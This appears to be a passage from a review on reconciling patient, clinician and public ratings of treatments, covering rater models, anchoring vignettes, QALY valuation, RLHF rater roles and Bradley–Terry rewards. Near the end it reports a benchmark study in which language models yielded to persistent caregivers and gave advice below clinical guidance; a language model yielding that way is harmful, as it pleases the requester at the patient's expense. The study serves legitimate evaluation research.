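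Ratings of a treatment may have no such answer. Suppose any rating above 6 counts as "good" and any other as "poor". In the 100 episodes under policy A, clinicians then rate all 80 episodes with L good and all 20 with H poor, and patients do the reverse. If three clinicians rate every episode and the patients count as a fourth rater, the majority vote always matches the clinicians' ratings. Step 2 therefore gives each clinician an accuracy of 100% and the patients zero. Step 3 confirms the first guess, and the algorithm stops. Because a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, the algorithm even counts the patients' ratings as support for the clinicians' view.

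With three panels of patients and one clinician, the same procedure would give the clinician an accuracy of zero, even though the treatments had not changed. The evaluator can't tell from the ratings alone who is right, because the model fits the data equally well if the labels "good" and "poor" are swapped on the hidden states. The procedure treats the majority as correct only because the algorithm starts from the majority vote, or because the evaluator has assumed in advance that most raters are fairly accurate. The default settings in Pullin and colleagues' software include a weak assumption of this kind.

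*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when raters label the same items and may each have systematic biases. Patients and clinicians who want different things from treatment seem to fit that description, so the evaluator has to rule out a difference in values before using the model. According to *AGORA* (2026), the model is also wrong when quality varies continuously, even if all raters have the same quality in mind, because it sorts quality into separate classes.

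One remedy is to allow a separate true answer for each group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, about 80% of them in one group and 20% in another. As the groups' true answers differed on more items, the Dawid–Skene model and four other methods recovered the minority's answers less accurately but remained accurate for the majority. The paper's own model, which gives each group its own answer, recovered most answers for both. The test favoured this model because the simulated members of each group shared one opinion, as the model assumes. Where members of a group disagree among themselves, the evaluator can follow Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, and estimate how the ratings are distributed instead of looking for one correct rating.

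### Different use of the scale

Two people can rate the same thing differently. *Application of a Bayesian graded response model to characterize areas of disagreement* (Atkinson, Reeve and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study in which orthopaedic surgeons sorted hip fractures into four levels of severity from the same radiographs. The surgeons agreed on mild fractures. But surgeon A would probably place one radiograph in level III and another in level IV, while surgeon D would place them in levels II and III. Since both had the same images and ranked these fractures in the same order, D probably just requires a worse fracture before moving up a level.

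Item response models separate the severity of a case from the rater's thresholds. They come from educational testing, where they separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of each exam question. Here the raters take the place of the questions. In a graded response model, the probability that a rater gives grade k or higher is

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − κ_k)))

Atkinson and colleagues measure severity, θ, in standard deviations from the average patient. The slope α measures how sharply the rater responds to greater severity, and κ_k sets the threshold for grade k. The probability reaches 50% when θ = κ_k / α.

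Atkinson and colleagues fitted this model to reports on 13 symptoms from 940 people receiving cancer treatment. Patients rated up to three aspects of each symptom: how often it occurred, how severe it was and how much it interfered with daily life. Clinicians gave each symptom a single grade without seeing the patients' answers. The records did not identify individual clinicians, so the researchers grouped them into 45 "clinics" by hospital and type of cancer.

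The estimates for pain show how far the thresholds differ. For patients' ratings of severity, α is 5.69 and the κ for "moderate" is 1.21, so patients begin to call pain at least moderate at 1.21 / 5.69 = 0.21 standard deviations above average. The same calculation gives 0.28 for one clinic and 1.68 for another. If a patient's pain is one standard deviation above average, the patient and the first clinic would probably both call it moderate or worse, while the second clinic would probably call it mild.

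The gap also grows with severity. Twenty-four patients reported rare, mild pain that interfered a little with their lives, and clinicians graded 21 of them as mild. Another 24 reported frequent, severe pain that interfered quite a bit. Clinicians graded 5 of those as severe, 10 as moderate and 9 as mild. For fatigue, the model's estimate of the gap is nearly two grades for patients two standard deviations above average. This is another reason not to correct clinicians' grades by a fixed amount.

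This doesn't prove that clinicians use the scale differently. A clinician who never heard about a patient's pain gives the same low grades as one who heard about it and thought it mild, and the model would assign both a high threshold. The evidence from the surgeons is clearer because they all graded the same images. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain where the differences come from, and their data did not let them check how well it fits.

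### Anchoring vignettes

Clinicians and patients can judge the same written case, even though clinicians cannot undergo a patient's treatment. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed this idea into a method called anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people described in the vignettes. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how respondents rate the imaginary people reveal differences in how they use the scale.

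King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated people described in short vignettes, including a man who could not vote and suffered in silence without clean drinking water. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers placed people's ratings of themselves relative to their ratings of the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

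The method assumes that everyone sees the same level of health or political influence in a given description (vignette equivalence) and that people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to themselves (response consistency). The second assumption is probably safer for clinicians, who rate other people in both cases, than for patients, who may judge a stranger's pain more strictly or leniently than their own.

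Vignette equivalence, which means that all raters understand a vignette in the same way, may be harder to achieve between patients and clinicians. According to *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems*, people with personal experience of a health problem may rate vignettes about it differently from those without. A patient who has lived with nausea for months may take "frequent nausea" to mean something worse than a doctor who has only treated it would.

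The assumptions have also failed in practice. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues tested them in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (2013), which covered people aged 50 and over at sites in eight African and Asian countries. They checked response consistency by comparing ratings with measurements such as walking speed and memory tests, which only a few hundred participants had taken. Neither assumption held across countries, so the researchers concluded that they could not use the vignettes to adjust ratings from different countries. Yet average ratings had nearly always put the vignettes in the intended order. So even when patients and clinicians rank shared cases in the same order, an evaluator can't assume that both groups see the same distance between the cases.

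### Converting clinician points into patient points

If each party's scale is a stretched or shifted version of a common one, two shared cases are enough to convert it. King and colleagues give the formula

µ = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

where y is the rating to convert, and z₁ and z₂ are the same rater's ratings of the worse and the better case. A µ of 0 means "as good as the worse case", and a µ of 1 means "as good as the better one".

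Suppose patients rate the two cases 4 and 8, while clinicians rate them 5 and 7. The same distance is four points on the patients' scale and two on the clinicians', so one clinician point equals two patient points. The clinicians' value of 7.2 for policy A gives µ = (7.2 − 5) / 2 = 1.1, which converts to 4 + 1.1 × 4 = 8.4 on the patients' scale. Their value of 6.0 for policy B gives µ = 0.5, which converts to 6.0 on the patients' scale.

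| | Policy A | Policy B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5.8 | 7.0 | +1.2 |
| Clinicians, original points | 7.2 | 6.0 | −1.2 |
| Clinicians, patient points | 8.4 | 6.0 | −2.4 |
| Equal-weight average after conversion | 7.1 | 6.5 | −0.6 |

Before the conversion, both policies averaged 6.5. After it, the clinicians' loss from choosing B over A is twice the patients' gain, so equal weights favour A. Because the policies were tied, A wins whenever a clinician point is worth more than one patient point. B would have won if the shared cases had shown that a clinician point was worth less than that, for example 0.9 patient points.

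The conversion assumes that patients and clinicians see the same difference in quality between the two cases. If clinicians gave them 5 and 7 because they think the cases are not very different, the conversion makes their opinions look twice as strong as they are. The evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing cases on which the parties have little reason to disagree, such as an episode that went badly in every respect and one that went well in every respect. She must also assume that a one-point difference means the same anywhere on a party's scale, and that each party rates written cases by the same standard as real episodes. Even a correct conversion doesn't establish that one person's welfare can be compared with another's.

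### When a patient's standard changes

A patient's use of the scale can change during an illness. Someone who rated a dull ache 7 out of 10 for pain before surgery may rate the same ache 3 afterwards, having learned what severe pain is like. Researchers use the term "response shift" for this change in a patient's standard. It can make a treatment look better or worse than it was, and can make the patient's ratings differ from those of clinicians whose standard has stayed the same.

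*Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* (Thune, Falk Erhag and colleagues, 2026) describes the related puzzle of why older people tend to rate their health as fairly good even as illness and disability become more common. Of the 2,944 Swedes aged 60 to 85 surveyed, 77% called their health good or very good. The researchers suggest that people adapt their standards as they age, for instance by comparing themselves with others their age or paying more attention to what they can still do. Surveying each person only once does not show this change directly.

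In one common test, patients rate their earlier condition again after treatment. Suppose a patient rates her health 5 before treatment and 6 afterwards, but then says it was really a 3 at the start. Her original ratings show a gain of 1 point, but by her present standard the gain is 3. However, she may remember her earlier state as worse than it was, or want to believe the treatment helped. Asking her to rate the same vignettes before and after treatment avoids relying on her memory, though illness may change how she reads them.

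The evaluator should correct only for changes in how raters use the scale. If a patient now cares less about running and more about playing with her grandchildren, her new rating reflects new priorities. Converting it back to the old standard would replace her present view with one she no longer holds.

### Different information

Patients may not know that a comfortable treatment is damaging their kidneys, and clinicians may not know that another treatment is keeping a patient awake. In the QUACK trial, physicians recorded far less pain than patients reported. The physicians may not have known about the pain, or may have thought it too minor to record. The researchers could have helped to distinguish these explanations by showing the physicians the patients' forms and asking them to grade again.

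To run this test, the evaluator keeps each party's first ratings, shows half of the raters what the other party knew, and asks everyone to rate the same episodes again. The other half, who get no new information, show how much ratings change just from rating a second time. She should present facts, such as test results or a symptom diary, but withhold the other party's scores, because patients who see their doctors' scores may defer to them.

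Suppose the patients in the worked example learn that treatment H raises the risk of a serious bleed, and their rating of it falls from 9 to 7. Their value for policy A becomes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4, and for policy B it becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.0. They still prefer B, but by 0.6 points instead of 1.2, so half their original preference depended on not knowing about the risk.

### Different questions and different values

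When people rate a treatment from 1 to 10, they have to decide what to consider. A patient may rate how the treatment felt, while a clinician rates whether it followed the guidelines. Raters can consider different things even when the question is narrow. On the standard scale that clinicians use for side effects, a symptom can count as grade 3 because it required medical treatment, whereas patients are asked only how severe it felt.

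The evaluator can find out why the ratings differ by asking both parties to rate each aspect separately. Suppose they agree that treatment L deserves 5 for comfort and 8 for safety, and that H deserves 9 for comfort and 4 for safety. The patients' overall ratings in the worked example then match the comfort ratings and the clinicians' match the safety ratings, as they would if patients considered only comfort and clinicians only safety. The evaluator can then ask for a new overall rating that takes both aspects into account. If both parties move to about 6.5 for each treatment, the original question caused the disagreement. If patients still give H a 9 and clinicians still give it a 4, they attach different importance to comfort and safety.

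A difference in values can remain even when everyone has the facts and understands the question. A patient with advanced cancer may want to stop chemotherapy and spend her remaining months at home, while her oncologist would choose another round for the chance of a longer life. The evaluator can test for this directly by asking both parties about the same trade-off, for example how much extra risk of a serious bleed they would accept for a month without pain. Their answers are better evidence of a difference in values than the failure of the other tests to explain the gap, since those tests may have missed something.

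Written reasons can also help explain why ratings differ. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to questions where people's backgrounds might matter. Three participants judged each set of three answers, marking every answer acceptable or not and giving a short reason. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two of the answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. This is weak evidence of shared values, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would have produced the same result for about 80% of questions. The reasons are more useful because they can show whether a rater rejected an answer for its content or had a different question in mind. For instance, someone who dates the country's independence to 1957 is thinking of the Federation of Malaya, while someone who says 1963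 is thinking of the formation of Malaysia.

No statistical correction can remove a difference in values. The evaluator has to decide whose judgement should count on which matters.

### What child psychiatry has learned from disagreement

When psychiatrists assess children, they routinely receive conflicting reports from parents, teachers and the children themselves. De Los Reyes and Kazdin (2005), in *Informant Discrepancies in the Assessment of Childhood Psychopathology*, argue that these conflicts are informative. A child may be aggressive at home and calm at school, in which case a parent and a teacher can disagree and both be right. Informants may also explain the same behaviour differently, with a parent blaming the child's character and the child blaming the situation.

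*A New Approach to Integrating Data From Multiple Informants in Psychiatric Assessment and Research* (Kraemer et al., 2003) suggests choosing informants so that the causes of their disagreement can be separated. It treats each report as a combination of the child's actual characteristic, the setting in which the informant sees the child, the informant's perspective, and error. A mother and a teacher both observe the child from outside but in different settings, so a difference between their reports suggests an effect of setting. The child reports on their own experience in both settings, so a difference between the child's report and the average of the two adults' reports suggests an effect of perspective.

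Patients feel the treatment and live with it at home, while clinicians observe it in a clinic, so their ratings alone cannot show which difference explains a disagreement. A caregiver who sees the patient at home but does not feel the treatment can help separate the two explanations. If the caregiver's report of visible problems matches the patient's, the clinician is probably missing what happens outside the clinic. If it matches the clinician's, the patient may be feeling something that observers cannot see.

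Critics object to how researchers have used the differences between raters' reports. *The Equivalence of Regression Models Using Difference Scores and Models Using Separate Scores for Each Informant* (Laird and Weems, 2011) shows that subtracting one report from another adds no information to the two reports. If P is the patient's score and C the clinician's, a model that predicts an outcome from b × (P − C) is the same as one that uses both scores but forces their effects to be equal and opposite, b and −b. The difference may therefore appear to predict the outcome when only the patient's score does.

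The link between disagreement and survival in the QUACK trial has a similar weakness, because the number of disagreements largely reflected how many symptoms the patient had. To find out whether disagreement itself matters, an evaluator should enter the two parties' ratings separately in the statistical model, then test whether adding a particular combination, such as a high rating from the patient and a low one from the clinician, improves the prediction of the outcome.

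## Deciding what each party's rating counts for

When patients and clinicians want different things from a treatment, the evaluator has to decide what to ask each party to contribute. The answer may differ for pain and for the risk of a bleed.

### Three roles for a rater

Companies that train language models face a similar problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they pay people to rate the models' answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for these raters: extending the designer's judgement, giving evidence, and holding authority.

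Some raters are there to apply the designer's judgement to more cases than the designer has time to grade. Suppose a hospital's safety committee writes a marking guide and pays nurses to grade 10,000 AI answers by it. Each nurse should give the grade the committee would have given, and the committee can overrule her whenever it disagrees.

Raters who give evidence tell the designer something new, which may be a fact, such as whether a dose is toxic, or other people's opinions, such as whether patients find an answer patronising. The committee can still reach a different conclusion, but ignoring the evidence would be irrational.

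Raters with authority are entitled to a say because of who they are, even if they know no more than the designer. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has this authority. A panel can gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designer agrees to follow their decisions.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
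| Extending the designer's judgement | People who judge as the designer would | Compare them with the designer's answers or with each other | Majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Compare them with each other | Majority vote |
| Evidence about opinions | A representative sample, or people who know the group well | Do not expect agreement | Keep the share of people holding each view |
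| Authority | A random, representative sample | Do not expect agreement | Use a rule that the evaluator can defend as fair |

A majority vote suits questions of fact because it reduces error. If three clinicians judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time. There is no such error to remove when 60% of patients find a treatment bearable and 40% do not. The result to record is the split itself, which a single label of "bearable" would discard. Likewise, a low kappa among patients who are stating their own priorities doesn't mean they are bad raters.

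Evaluators often mix the roles without noticing. One of Coyne's examples is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. But they also told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose standard to use, so some raters may have applied the company's standard and others their own.

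Authority and extension contradict each other. If a hospital chose patient representatives for agreeing with its doctors, it could not honestly claim that patients had approved its policy. Coyne warns that such claims can seem to shift responsibility for harm from the designers to the raters. Evidence and authority are easier to reconcile. People can accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the court picked the jurors at random.

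### Separating the questions about a treatment

Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, since no single role suits them all. With a treatment, the evaluator can go further and separate what happened, or will probably happen, from how much it matters:

| Aspect | Question of fact | Who can best answer it | Question of value | Who has the best claim to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
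| Pain and burden | How did the treatment feel, and how much time did it take? | Patients | How much discomfort is a benefit worth? | The patient |
| Prognosis | What are the chances of recovery or a longer life? | Clinicians, using records of past patients | How much is extra time worth? | The patient |
| Safety | How likely is serious harm? | Clinicians and researchers | What risk is acceptable? | The patient, for risks to herself |
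| Cost to others | How much money, staff time and unpaid care does it take? | Hospital accountants and caregivers | Who should bear the cost? | Representatives of those who pay, and caregivers for their own time |

Some treatments raise questions in every row. Antibiotics for bronchitis, which the telemedicine patients rated slightly higher than no prescription, can cause side effects and help resistant bacteria spread to other people. A patient can decide to put up with the side effects, but she has no special right to accept the resistance on everyone else's behalf.

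The choice of roles can determine which policy wins. When the patients in the worked example learned that treatment H raised the risk of a serious bleed, their values became 5.4 for policy A and 6.0 for policy B. Clinicians still gave A 7.2 and B 6.0. If the clinicians' role is to give evidence about the risk of a bleed, and their ratings reflect only that risk, the patients' informed ratings already take it into account, and they favour B. Averaging the two parties' values would then count the risk twice and put A ahead, by 6.3 to 6.0.

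If clinicians also had other concerns, such as the cost to the hospital, the evaluator would need to ask about those separately. She would still have to decide how to weigh the different aspects against each other. Coyne accepts that separating the ratings does not solve this problem, and suggests asking which role should make that decision.

### Patients and the value of a state of health

Health economists have long disagreed about whether patients or the general public should judge how bad an illness is. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as less. In one common method, the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. Someone who answers "five" gives the condition a value of 0.5.

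Suppose patients value life with a chronic illness at 0.8 and the public values it at 0.5. A cure that gives someone ten years in full health instead of ten years with the illness gains 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 QALYs by the patients' values and 5 by the public's. But a drug that gives someone ten extra years with the illness gains 8 QALYs by the patients' values and 5 by the public's. Patients' higher ratings therefore make cures look less worthwhile and life-prolonging drugs look more so.

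In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 papers that argued for using ratings from either patients or the public. The most common argument for patients was that they know what the condition is like. Members of the public usually work from a short description, and they tend to focus on what an illness takes away and overlook the parts of life it doesn't affect. Some authors worried that patients would exaggerate their suffering to get treatment. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which weakens the case for treating them.

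The main objection to patients' ratings is that people adapt to poor health. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, accept that some adaptation deserves to count, such as learning new skills or taking up a different sport. They are less comfortable with ratings that stay high because the patient denies her limitations, has forgotten what full health is like or has stopped expecting much.

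However, patients don't always give higher ratings. Brazier and colleagues cite evidence that people who have had mental health problems may rate states of poor mental health lower than the general public does, so an evaluator can't assume that patients will understate every illness.

Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are probably the more accurate source, mainly because they are better informed, though they do not consider the matter settled. (One of them has published a set of values based on people's ratings of their own health.)

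### Why disabled people rate their lives higher than outsiders expect

Much of this argument concerns disability. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes a 1999 study in which Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with physical disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Researchers call this the disability paradox because outsiders expect much lower ratings.

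Some researchers think the outsiders are mistaken. Someone who imagines being blind may picture the shock of losing her sight rather than an ordinary day ten years later. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, healthy people overestimate the emotional effect of a disability and underestimate how far people adapt. Differences in how the two groups use the rating scale contribute to the gap, but research suggests they are not its main cause.

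Others think that disabled people's ratings can conceal a loss. A person may be content with her life and still have fewer opportunities than before. Some papers in Helgesson and colleagues' review compare her to a contented slave, who is harmed by slavery even if he is happy. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people living with the neurological disease ALS and a feeding tube, gives a different reason for caution. It argues that people asked about their quality of life report the good things they still experience, rather than weighing good against bad. If so, a high rating shows that life still has good things in it, but not how much a treatment would add.

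*How disability affects well being*, a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, summarises evidence that disabled people have lower well-being on average than other people, and that prejudice and exclusion explain only part of the difference. It also reports that well-being usually drops sharply after someone becomes disabled and recovers incompletely, but is typically still good. Outsiders are therefore right that disability tends to lower well-being, but they often exaggerate by how much.

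How far to trust the ratings also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy. For example, a wheelchair user who has grown used to a hospital without ramps may accurately report that she is happy. Her report is good evidence about her life, but it does not excuse the hospital from building ramps. The chapter also warns that routinely distrusting what disabled people say about themselves is itself an injustice.

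An evaluator should therefore be careful with a policy that saves money by offering less rehabilitation, because patients might adapt and rate their lives as highly as before. Besides collecting their ratings, she would need to measure what they can no longer do and ask them whether they would have wanted the rehabilitation.

### The right to decide about one's own body

A competent patient can refuse an operation even if her surgeon correctly predicts that she will regret refusing. Her authority does not depend on how accurate her ratings are. It also does not depend on how well she represents other people, as the authority of Coyne's panels does.

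This right covers only a patient's own treatment. If 70% of patients prefer treatment H, that majority is not entitled to impose it on the other 30%. The right therefore supports policies that let each patient choose or refuse, rather than a policy that gives everyone whatever patients prefer on average. It also does not oblige a clinician to provide whatever a patient demands.

An AI system that asks patients what they want must also act on the answer. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models one cancer case and one heart case, with statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Each model also rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5, but these ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, depending on the model. With only two cases, neither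 with an agreed right answer, the study cannot show how much the advice should have changed. It does show why an evaluator should check what a system recommends rather than whether it says it has considered the patient's values.

### Clinicians, delayed harm and paternalism

Clinicians may know about harm that will appear only years after the patient has rated the treatment. They also see many people on each treatment, while a patient who received H usually does not know how she would have done on L. In the German study of online medical advice, patients did not give lower ratings to the answers that physicians had flagged.

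These are good reasons to treat clinicians' ratings as evidence about safety and prognosis. Outcome records, where they exist, are often better evidence than a clinician's impression, because clinicians remember some patients more vividly than others and may never learn what happened to those who left.

Knowing a treatment's consequences does not entitle a clinician to decide whether they are worth it for the patient. Overriding a patient's choice for her own good is paternalism, and it is especially dangerous when the clinician misjudges her quality of life. In a US survey cited in *Surrogate Wars*, 82.4% of physicians thought that disabled people had a worse quality of life than others, which is correct on average. But the article also cites evidence that clinicians greatly misjudge life with a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% of them imagined that they would be glad to be alive with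 one, while 92% of people with such an injury said they were.

*Surrogate Wars* also recounts a case from Texas, where an ethics committee met to consider withdrawing a woman's life support. According to her daughter, the physician chairing the meeting proposed to reach a conclusion by asking "five simple questions", beginning with whether her mother could feed herself. A physician can answer that question accurately, but the answer does not settle whether the woman's life was worth continuing.

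Clinicians have a stronger claim to refuse a treatment than to impose one. They may decline to give a treatment they consider harmful, and evaluators should record such refusals separately from low ratings.

### The public and shared costs

Members of the public pay for much of healthcare through taxes or insurance, including care they will never use. Many papers in Helgesson and colleagues' review conclude that the public should therefore decide how much each state of health is worth. Some add that people who do not know which illnesses they will get are more impartial than patients.

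Helgesson and colleagues object that paying for healthcare may entitle people to a say in how the money is spent, but does not teach them what an illness is like. In Coyne's terms, the argument gives the public authority over budgets, while surveys use the public as a source of evidence about illnesses that most respondents have never had. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, makes the related point that respondents to these surveys consider their own health, not how the health service should set priorities. When researchers ask about society's priorities for care at the end of life, many people favour improving quality of life over prolonging life.

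As of 2017, Sweden preferred the values of people who had the condition, while agencies in Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK preferred the general public's. In August 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reported that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to fund, would adopt a new set of values from the general public. These are higher on average than the old ones. As in the example above, higher values favour treatments that prolong life over those that improve it.

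In an analysis of past decisions, commissioned by NICE, the new values lowered the cost per QALY by a median of 12% for cancer medicines and raised it by a median of 59% for medicines that treated other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, without prolonging life. The second figure comes from only 11 estimates, and NICE does not expect a significant loss of access to these medicines, partly because small price cuts could offset the change. Still, NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) acknowledges that the new values will probably disadvantage some disabled people. NICE defends the values as a more accurate reflection of what the public now cares about.

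People who aren't asked can lose out under any of these arrangements. NICE's new values cover only adults. For dental disease in very young children, *Developing an Australian utility value set* explains that the children cannot value their own health, so adults must do it for them. Surveys of patients also miss some people. In a Swedish survey of about 46,000 adults who valued their own health, only 0.1% were in the worst category for mobility, and Brazier and colleagues point out that the sickest people may be unable or unwilling to take part. An evaluator should list the affected groups that gave no ratings, since even a high average leaves out their views.

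Brazier and colleagues favour a compromise in which the public still supplies the values but first learns more about living with the condition. In one study, people gave rheumatoid arthritis higher values after hearing recordings of patients describing how they had adapted. In another, 15 members of the public discussed a range of health states without hearing from patients, and their values did not change significantly. Brazier and colleagues caution that values closer to patients' own are not necessarily better informed.

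### When the person giving feedback does not bear the result

Parents and adult children often ask for medical advice on someone else's behalf. Under the American Medical Association's guidance, people who decide for an adult patient should follow the patient's known wishes or, if those aren't known, the patient's best interests. A caregiver's tiredness and expenses also matter, but as burdens on the caregiver rather than as evidence about what is good for the patient.

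*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give worse advice to please a caregiver. Its benchmark, CareDistance, contains 450 cases drawn from clinical guidance, split equally among older adults, children and animals. Each case has a recommended course of action and an inferior one. A language model played the caregiver for up to five exchanges, either asking neutral questions or repeatedly requesting the inferior care. Another model judged the advice.

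The researchers looked at cases in which a model had given appropriate advice in response to a neutral question. Requests for inferior care increased the share that later received inappropriate advice by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share rose from 19.3% to 70.2%. Most of its failures came only after the caregiver persisted. Its first answer was inappropriate in 7.1% of cases, and the total reached 42.0% after one more exchange.

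The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the automatic judge. In a smaller set of conversations that two medical trainees also reviewed, the increase was 46.7 points by the judge's ratings but 20.0 and 16.7 by the trainees'. The caregivers were also unusually persistent by design, so the results do not show how often such failures happen in practice.

Mishra and colleagues then used 112 cases about older adults to compare requests from the patient with the same requests from the patient's adult child. Inappropriate advice increased by 35.4 points when the patient asked and by 33.4 points when the child did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8.3 points less for the child to 4.5 points more, so the models may treat the two somewhat differently, but there is little evidence that they do. The models also seldom asked what the patient wanted. When a caregiver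 requested inferior care, they asked this in 12.6% of the first inappropriate answers, and in 17.5% of final answers where the advice had stayed appropriate.

In a test on the children's cases, telling the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences somewhat reduced inappropriate advice. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 56.7% to 42.1% when caregivers combined a request for inferior care with something such as an emotional appeal.

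CareDistance measures how models behave and does not settle whose rating should count. It uses clinical guidance as the standard for good care, whoever is asking. A competent patient may have good reasons to choose a treatment that the guidance ranks lower, such as spending less time in hospital. If her son made that choice for her, he would need to show that it reflected her wishes or interests.

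The results give an evaluator reason to be wary of a caregiver's high rating, which may be high because the system agreed to a request that was bad for the patient. The evaluator should ask the caregiver how the treatment affected their own life, what they saw happen to the patient, and what they think the patient would say. The last answer is a proxy rating and should not be counted as the patient's own.

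## What is lost when ratings are pooled

An evaluator may decide with care what each party's ratings should count for, but the decision has no effect if all the ratings then go into one file without a record of who gave them. In the worked example, suppose clinicians rate all 100 episodes, while a random half of the patients, 40 on treatment L and 10 on H, return the form. The evaluator averages the 150 ratings, using importance weights for policy B as before:

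- Policy A: (100 × 7.2 + 50 × 5.8) / 150 = 6.73
- Policy B: (100 × 6.0 + 50 × 7.0) / 150 = 6.33

Policy A wins by 0.4 points when the ratings are pooled, but the two policies tie at 6.5 when patients and clinicians count equally. Clinicians supplied two thirds of the ratings, which gave them an implicit weight of two thirds that nobody chose. If every patient and only half of the clinicians had responded, B would have won by 6.67 to 6.27, even though nobody's opinion of either treatment had changed.

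People who respond are seldom a random sample of those asked. Suppose all 20 patients on H return the form but only 40 of the 80 on L do. Their average rating of policy A is then (40 × 5 + 20 × 9) / 60 = 6.33 instead of 5.8. An evaluator who knows each rater's party and treatment can correct this by averaging the ratings from patients on L and H separately and weighting the two averages 80 to 20. This does not work if, among patients on the same treatment, those who responded liked it better than those who did not respond.

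This kind of pooling is common in machine learning. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many systems already turn conflicting preferences into collective decisions, "often implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny".

### Comparisons and the Borda score

Companies that train language models usually ask raters which of two answers they prefer, since this is easier than giving each answer a score. The developers then fit a reward model, most often the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers option x to option y is

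P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two options with equal rewards each win half the time. An option whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%. Each option has a single reward, so the model treats all raters as one person whose choices vary randomly.

When raters really do disagree, the model still produces a ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that options come out in the order of their Borda scores, named after an 18th-century voting theorist. An option's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the data. (An option drawn against itself counts as half a win.) The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each option any reward at all:

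1. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The slope of the fitting error with respect to r(x) is proportional to the average of σ(r(x) − r(z)) − P(x beats z) over randomly drawn alternatives z. At the best fit the slope is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for x equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
2. For an option with reward t, the predicted average win rate is f(t), the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the alternatives. The function f is the same for every option, and it rises with t because every term in the average does.
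3. The Borda score of x is therefore f(r(x)), and an option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

No step in fitting the reward requires raters to agree. When L and H are the only options and clinicians supply two thirds of the comparisons, L wins 67% of them and its fitted reward is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than H's. An evaluator could easily mistake this difference for a measure of quality, but it depends entirely on how many comparisons each party supplied.

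Real reward models are more restricted because the same parameters have to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another, but the fitted model ranks the pair in the opposite order.

### Which alternatives the raters saw

A Borda score depends on the competition. Suppose clinicians supply 60% of the comparisons and everyone always chooses the treatment they prefer, so L beats H 60% of the time. The evaluator then adds H2, a less convenient form of H that everyone likes slightly less than H itself:

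| | Wins against L | Wins against H | Wins against H2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| H | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| H2 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

H moves into first place, although nobody has changed their mind about L or H. Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so near-duplicates are common in their training data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

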